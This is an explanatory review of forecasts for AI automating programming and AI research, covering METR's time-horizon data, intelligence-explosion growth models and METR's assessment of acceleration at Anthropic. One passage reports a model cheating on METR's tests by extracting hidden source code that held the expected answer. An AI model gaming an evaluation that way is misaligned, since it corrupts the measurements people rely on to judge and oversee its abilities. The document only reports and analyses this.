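| Inputs | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

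The paper discusses all of these values. The lowest present speed-up comes from a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The highest is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. That average had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so *u* − 1 had doubled about every two months. The paper lengthens this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Full models of the same process put the requirement at 32, which the paper considers slightly too high.

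The speed-up method has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon, and judging by the table, plausible errors in any one input would move the date by about a year or less. Its weakness is the evidence for those inputs. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, especially at a company that sells it. If that bias stays constant, the doubling time is still roughly right, according to the paper, but enthusiasm for a tool can easily grow as people use it more.

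The third method uses the revenue of AI companies, assuming that customers pay more for AI as it does more useful work. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had been growing tenfold a year and passed $10 billion by April 2026. Its programming tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, coincidentally the same as METR's latest figure. Unlike a test, revenue measures the value of AI in real work. But three more years of tenfold growth would take $10 billion to $10 trillion, about a third of American economic output, so this trend has to slow before long.

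All three methods give similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the same three people chose the inputs for each method and knew what the others predicted. Kokotajlo also lengthened his doubling time for coding speed-up partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

Each author weights the three methods and then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. Their August forecasts for the automated coder, which the project revised again in November, were:

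| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary slowdown would make the dates later.

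The medians are only about two years apart, but the 90% dates differ much more. Halstead gives a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder will arrive after January 2050, and Lifland gives the same chance that it will arrive after October 2070 or never. These forecasts cover only programming, which most forecasters expect AI to automate well before other work.

### Reanalyses of METR's data

Most of the statistical criticism of METR's chart concerns the level of the horizons and casts little doubt on the doubling time. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even if it comes from one or two people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times and for people who failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a person who gives up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished.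 A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope. If it did, its times for long tasks are too short compared with its times for short ones. METR would then underestimate the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and the true growth would be faster than its line shows.

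Some errors are larger for newer models, so they affect both the level and the slope of the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated 50% horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, equal to about one month of progress.

Cheating is harder to correct for. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. If newer models cheat more and reviewers miss some of it, the trend will look faster than it is.

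*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) challenges the slope most directly. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount whenever the time a human needs for it doubles. Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

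A doubling time averaged over all the years since 2019 therefore mixes easy doublings with hard ones. The recent trend is a better guide, since every leading model is now well past the easy stretch. Fithian's result also makes the recent acceleration more impressive, because the horizon has grown faster where each doubling is harder. But if difficulty could be flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, it could also rise unusually steeply for tasks of a month to a year, and no data yet cover those longer tasks.

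The shape of the trend is even less certain than its slope. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the January 2026 data. The curves fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's early finding that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola used models up to March 2025, so it doesn't settle which curve best describes the faster growth since then. The four-curve analysis also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. That error would shift a date based on the 80% horizon by about a year, whereas the choice of curve can determine whether the horizon ever reaches year-long tasks.

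METR's chart may also understate progress. People fail at long tasks more often than at short ones, so an AI could match them on a month-long task without succeeding half the time. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares AI with the human success rate at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%. By this method, AI would reach human level on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 with stronger human competitors. The objection to a fixed percentage is sound, but the forecast depends on knowing how often people fail, and METR designed its human trials mainly to measure how long people take. AI companies still had plenty of work for programmers at the end of 2026, so either the date was too early or matching people on METR's tasks is not enough to replace programmers.

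### Nine minutes at Google

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to estimate time horizons for real work, and concludes that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he projects for the same models from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer. Those in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, are 114 and 111 times longer.

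Naam took the horizons in this comparison from an extrapolation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR did not measure them. His ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when he compares its internal work with the best models in general instead of with the same model.

The 80% standard also makes the gap look larger. Some tasks that employees give an AI are impossible, or too unclear for anyone to do what the employee wanted. If these make up a fifth of the total, even a perfect AI can't exceed an 80% success rate at any task length. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, is far ahead of the other two companies.

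The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, which is 13 to 20 times shorter than the horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Even this gap is good evidence that METR's horizons don't describe ordinary work at an AI company.

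Naam's finding delays the date by less than the ratios suggest, though, if it is treated as a correction to the level of the horizon. An 80% horizon of 2,000 hours is about 13 doublings from 16 minutes. Internal horizons would reach 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2030 if they double every 3.6 months, and in 2034 if they double every seven months.

Naam's other claim, that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than METR's, therefore matters more. If internal horizons double every year, they won't reach 2,000 hours until about the end of 2039, and if they double every 22 months, until around 2050. His evidence for slow growth at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026. Employees also tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which can hold the success rate down. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding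 more often. A few more rounds of such data, with task difficulty held constant, would do more to settle the date than extending METR's chart again.

### From tasks to jobs

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not be a forecast for jobs. METR's test subjects start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knows the project would often finish much sooner, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do less than eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

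METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer must be able to mark them. A program can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised for anyone to use or extend. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result. Naam's figures from inside companies probably reflect the same problem.

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different time horizons. A critic replied in Transformer, a publication about AI, that the other benchmarks share METR's faults. The critic argued that many of them rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, that their tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. The benchmarks could therefore agree because they share errors.

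AI's ability varies even within a single company's programming work. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the checks that researchers make on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average horizon does not show this difference. A company that dismissed its programmers would need AI to handle even the work AI is worst at, unless the company could do without that work.

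But AI can be very useful long before it is reliable, because checking a result often takes less time than producing it. Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. The coding speed-up measures this usefulness directly, which is a good reason to prefer it to the time horizon for forecasting the automated coder.

Weak judgement is also less of an obstacle to the automated coder than to later milestones, because a company that replaced its programmers would still have human researchers to decide what to build and judge the result. OpenAI said in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days while people direct it, set priorities and judge the results. To replace those people as well, AI would have to do well at the open-ended work for which METR has no trend.

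## Models of AI that speeds up its own research

A trend in task length reflects how fast people build AI, so it becomes less reliable once AI does much of the building. Forecasters who expect that to happen soon use models of how AI progress feeds back into AI research. These models can't predict when AI will take over research, but they can show whether progress would then speed up, hold steady or slow down. Until recently, there was little evidence to test them against. In November 2026, METR reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

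### The argument, premise by premise

Good's 1965 argument has three premises. The first is that engineers can build a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. This is a strong assumption, because AI doesn't gain every ability at once. An AI may prove theorems better than any mathematician and still choose research projects badly, and Good's argument doesn't apply to such a machine. The second is that this machine will also be the best designer of machines, but designing AI is only partly intellectual work. Researchers test ideas by training models and running experiments, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the computers to finish. The third is that the process will repeat, but each improvement may be smaller than the last once designers have made the easy ones.

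Chalmers's 2010 version divides the argument into smaller steps. His first premise is that human-level AI will exist before long. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. This is a good reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it gives little support for the claim that it is close, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

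His second premise is that AI more intelligent than any person will soon follow, provided engineers reach human level by a method they can keep improving. Sceptics doubt that training language models is such a method, because the models learn mostly from human writing and might level off near the ability of the best writers. This objection has weakened because developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, where human ability does not limit them, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The objection is still serious for work that nobody can check quickly.

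The third premise, that superintelligence will follow soon after that, rests on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had no data showing whether the ability to design AI would keep pace with intelligence or fall behind. A loop in which better AI produces better AI is compatible with either outcome because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the existence of feedback "supplies no growth law by itself".

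### A model with one unknown

Economists who study innovation have a simple way to supply the growth law. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do. Let *R* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research that anyone has done so far. Both start at 1, and the model assumes:

*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is 2, each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency twice, and if *r* is 0.5, it takes two doublings of research to double efficiency once.

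Now suppose AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two parts: better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research done each month is proportional to *S*:

d*R*/d*t* = *kS*

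The growth rate of *R* is *kS*/*R*. Because *S* = *R*^*r*, the growth rate of *S* is *r* times as large, and *R* equals *S*^(1/*r*). Substituting gives:

growth rate of *S* = *rk* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

So each doubling of *S* multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*). The table shows three cases, and in each the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Second doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain |
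|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.41 | 4.2 months | 20 months |

With *r* at 0.7, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. With *r* at 1, the gains from better AI exactly offset the growing difficulty of research, and growth is exponential. With *r* at 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

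6 + 4.2 + 3 + 2.1 + … = 6/(1 − 1/√2) ≈ 20 months

This is hyperbolic growth again, with software in place of population.

### What stops it

Software can't become infinitely efficient, since any task needs some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows how far away that minimum is, but the formula would fail well before software reached it. With *r* at 2, the tenth doubling would take about eight days and the fifteenth less than a day and a half, which is too little time for a developer to train and test a new leading model.

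Suppose each doubling requires a new model, and developing one takes at least a month. The formula then holds for the first six doublings, a 64-fold gain over 18 months. After that, efficiency can double once a month at most. More efficient software might shorten training and so allow faster doublings. But a 64-fold gain followed by monthly doublings would already be an enormous change, so ruling out the infinity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

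The model also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, although in practice they partly duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce raises output by only 41%, the explosion takes about 38 months instead of 20 when *r* is 2. The threshold for *r* stays at 1 if the estimate of *r* already accounts for the duplication.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for language models halved every eight months. That gives an *r* of 2 if cumulative research doubled every sixteen months over the same period, but only 0.75 if it doubled every six. Companies don't publish their research effort, and headcount is a crude substitute because it counts a new graduate the same as the inventor of a major technique.

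*Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 study led by Ege Erdil, tried this for several kinds of software. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls it the most detailed study to date. The paper reports that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive. DeepMind's researchers took this as a reason to prepare for an explosion, which is sensible for safety planning, but the evidence doesn't show that an explosion is more likely than not.

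Tom Davidson has done much of the work on what *r* implies. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, he and Daniel Eth assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether software progress would then accelerate by itself. Davidson and Tom Houlden then built a model that also includes the speed-up at the moment of automation and the distance to the limits of software. They thought an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, a startling speed-up but far short of the infinity in the formula. They gave only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years.

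Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of research effort hides an important distinction between two kinds of AI progress, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks it is implausible that, as this implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

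An explosion then requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Improving efficiency alone would produce a vast number of AI researchers, but their work would be held up until people did the remaining tasks. With gains only in capability, the same computers would be spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to measure how quickly AI takes on longer tasks, and estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happens in 49% of simulations that draw each input from its range.

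That result seems to make an explosion about as likely as not, but for years it could be hard to tell from outside whether one had begun. If *r* is 1.07 and the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes a little over four years, compared with five years at *r* = 1, and the infinity is more than eleven years away. At the top of Tadepalli's range for efficiency, the infinity arrives in about 18 months, while at the bottom even a sixteenfold gain takes more than ten years. A forecast therefore depends more on how far *r* is above 1 than on whether it exceeds 1 at all.

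Better data on how fast efficiency improves would help these forecasts more than anything else. An explosion never happens in the 20% of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of the 20% with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of progress differ by a factor of about ten.

### Harder ideas and scarce computers

Ideas get harder to find, as critics often point out. AI researchers, for example, have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of data, and nobody can make those gains again. The model already includes this effect. An *r* of 1 means that ideas get harder to find exactly as fast as the AI workforce grows, so a critic who accepts an estimate of *r* can't subtract something more for harder ideas. The objection does apply to the assumption that *r* is constant. Past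 data come from a period when research effort grew by a modest factor, whereas an explosion would use up many more of the easy ideas in a short time, and *r* might fall as that happened.

The need for experiments is a stronger objection. Historically, AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computers together. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow while the supply of computers stayed the same. Suppose, as Cotra does in a simple calculation, that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If only labour grows, then:

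d*R*/d*t* = *k*√*S*

Each doubling of *S* now multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1/2 − 1/*r*), so progress speeds up only if *r* exceeds 2. The case in the last row of the table above would become ordinary exponential growth.

Defenders of the explosion reply that efficient software also reduces the computation needed for experiments, so a team that can train a model with half the computation can run twice as many trials. If this applied fully, the threshold would return to 1. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and leading models keep getting bigger, so trials at a realistic scale may not need any less computation.

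Data from AI companies haven't settled whether a shortage of computing would hold back AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to figures from four leading developers in 2025. In one, labour and computing were substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for scarce computers. In the other, which took account of the growing size of leading AI models, they were complements, so scarce computers would hold research back however many AI researchers there were. Tadepalli says his model leaves out computing for experiments, so the 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

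Work that AI can't do is a bottleneck of the same kind. By Tadepalli's formula, if AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour raises total output at most about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. The last few tasks eventually limit the speedup, but AI could make research many times faster before anyone automates them.

### METR inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up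 the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

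The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't reflect the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would exaggerate the change since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor comparison.

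Unreleased models also affect the evidence for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that a single model, Mythos, caused a jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that argument much harder to sustain. Outsiders who follow only public releases therefore see an acceleration late.

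METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also found no bottleneck in computing or data. But AI could not yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

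The 80% is the figure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. The evidence METR could not publish included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

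METR disclosed pressures on its judgement. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These pressures would mostly push METR towards conclusions that Anthropic liked, but it is unclear which conclusions those were, because the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

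### A late arrival instead of a feedback loop

Reasoning models offer a rival explanation that does not depend on help from AI. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that leading scores on the Epoch index had already started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, accounted for almost all of that change. Anthropic's scores did not start rising about twice as fast until late 2025.

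Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration needs a different explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which supports part of this account.

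This explanation fits the public data well. It would account for the lower figure across all developers, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it doesn't explain as well why METR, after seeing the private evidence, attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Future scores might help to decide, because a late switch to a better training method should produce a steeper but straight line, while a feedback loop should eventually make the line curve upward. However, a straight line wouldn't rule out a large contribution from AI, because companies need ever more research labour just to maintain a faster pace as ideas get harder to find.

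### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) works out how much more, in three steps, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the private version.

Her first step separates software from computers. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. If software used to provide a fraction *f* of the growth, and computing continues to grow at its old rate, then doubling the total requires software progress to speed up by a factor of:

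1 + 1/*f*

The result is 3 if software provided half of the growth and 2.5 if it provided two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

If labour and computing for experiments are equally important, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4 to 9 times for progress to speed up 2 to 3 times.

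The last step accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. After months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements than they otherwise would have, and the number of human researchers is growing no faster than before. AI must therefore provide more help than it did when the acceleration began. Cotra estimates about tenfold but calls this very uncertain.

Tenfold here means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, including reading and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same measure, which it calls serial labour acceleration, and in April described even a fourfold gain as very unlikely.

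The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research output rises with the square root of labour. If output rose with labour to the power 0.7, a twofold to threefold speed-up in software would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. With a power of 0.3, it would need 10 to 39 times. Cotra's figure agrees with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold gain, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Kwa (2026), also at METR, supports a large effect but does not confirm a tenfold one. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter of 2026, though some of his colleagues disagree.

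Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year, but her own calculation gives a reason for caution. If doubling progress takes ten times the labour because experiments limit what labour can do, the next tenfold increase in labour will also produce much less than tenfold progress. If progress grows with the square root of labour, that increase would speed up software progress only about 3.2 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The assumption that makes the present gain in labour look large also raises the returns to research, *r*, needed for an explosion from 1 to 2. The present gain could be that large and the acceleration could still compound, but only if returns to research are high or if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

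### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts within a week. In August, Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that all the project's forecasters now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

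Lifland's forecast moved at least two years earlier in less than three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had put his median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, at January 2030. The group is also back to the year in its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

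The group calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 1.7. This is five months ahead of the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the group's own model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November 2026 at less than 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

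Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Two involve research taste, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in labour that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
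| Extend the growing research speed-up per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that show a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

They also cite a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's simulations met that condition about half the time.

The standard way to update a model is to keep only the runs that match the new measurement, but here fewer than one run in 25 matches. If the model had been trustworthy, its users should have doubted the measurement. At 4%, the odds against such an acceleration were 24 to 1, so METR's result would have to be 24 times as likely with the acceleration as without it to make the acceleration an even bet. A measurement that could easily be 1.3 instead of 2 is not strong enough evidence for that. Lifland and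 colleagues concluded instead that the model had been wrong, which seems right, although they could not establish why. But the February 2027 date comes from the same model, and conditioning on one new number doesn't fix it. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later.

The other four methods don't depend on the model, and their results roughly agree. But most of them draw on the same few sources, chiefly Anthropic's benchmark scores and reports from its staff. If nostalgebraist is right about why the scores have risen faster, extrapolating that trend would make several of the dates too early at once.

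All the group's forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The equivalent assumption made little difference in August, but it mattered a great deal by November, because Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Lifland and colleagues were themselves urging a pause. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Accounting for a possible slowdown would therefore bring the forecast below 50% without any change in views about the technology.

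Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 at a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He complains that people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have believed what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months. He is partly right, but both companies profit when people believe their technology is advancing fast, so an outside assessment is better evidence, even with most of its supporting data missing.

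### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known sceptics of short timelines. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

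Patel cites METR's report and Anthropic's statement that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. His main argument, though, compares AI research with mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems by trying persistently and connecting ideas from different fields. Patel largely accepts critics' view that AI still can't pose deep questions or open up new areas, but he argues that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. AI companies want a training method that works and, unlike mathematicians, don't much care why it works. Improvements such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, combined existing ideas.

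The comparison leaves out the cost of checking. A computer can verify a formal proof for almost nothing, so an AI can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and keep the one that works. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which can cost millions of dollars if the method matters only at large scale. Progress in mathematics therefore shows that AI can supply the ideas, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly a company could test them. Patel's argument is strongest for the many small improvements that can be confirmed with cheap experiments.

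Erdil, who led the 2024 study of returns to research, expects slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion in which Erdil and Kokotajlo gave different chances that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The table compares their views with the others.

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Event | Forecast |
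|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion to AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Explosion to AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

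Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, ten years earlier than 2050. Full automation is a much broader event than an intelligence explosion, and he thinks there is about a one in five chance of an explosion within little more than two years. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either one is high enough to require a plan.

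Kokotajlo and Erdil differ more in their expectations for the coming year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

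## Short-range AI forecasts that have been scored

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so it will be clear in about a year whether he was right. A forecast for 2050 takes much longer to test, but many of the people who gave long-range dates have also made forecasts that have already proved right or wrong.

### What a score can show

Scoring a forecast requires a rule for deciding what happened, which "AI will transform science by 2030" lacks. "An AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025" comes close to having one, but someone must still settle which systems are eligible and who marks their answers.

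Researchers often use the Brier score to grade forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 10% for an event that then happens scores 0.81.

That is a bad score, but it doesn't prove that 10% was wrong, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Good forecasters are calibrated, meaning that about a tenth of the events they rate at 10% happen, and about half of those they rate at 50%. Checking this takes dozens of questions. A single event is more useful for comparing two forecasters. If one gave it 40%, the other gave it 10%, and it happened, that is four-to-one evidence for the first forecaster.

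### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In their 2016 survey, Grace and others asked AI researchers when they expected AI to reach 32 specific milestones, as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened and judged the researchers "just right". By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late. Events fell outside their confidence range for only one milestone. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, and it had not.

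About half of the milestones, including the hardest, had neither happened nor reached their forecast dates when Alexander graded them. The table shows a selection, with dates from the 2022 survey, in which Grace repeated the questions.

| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
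| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

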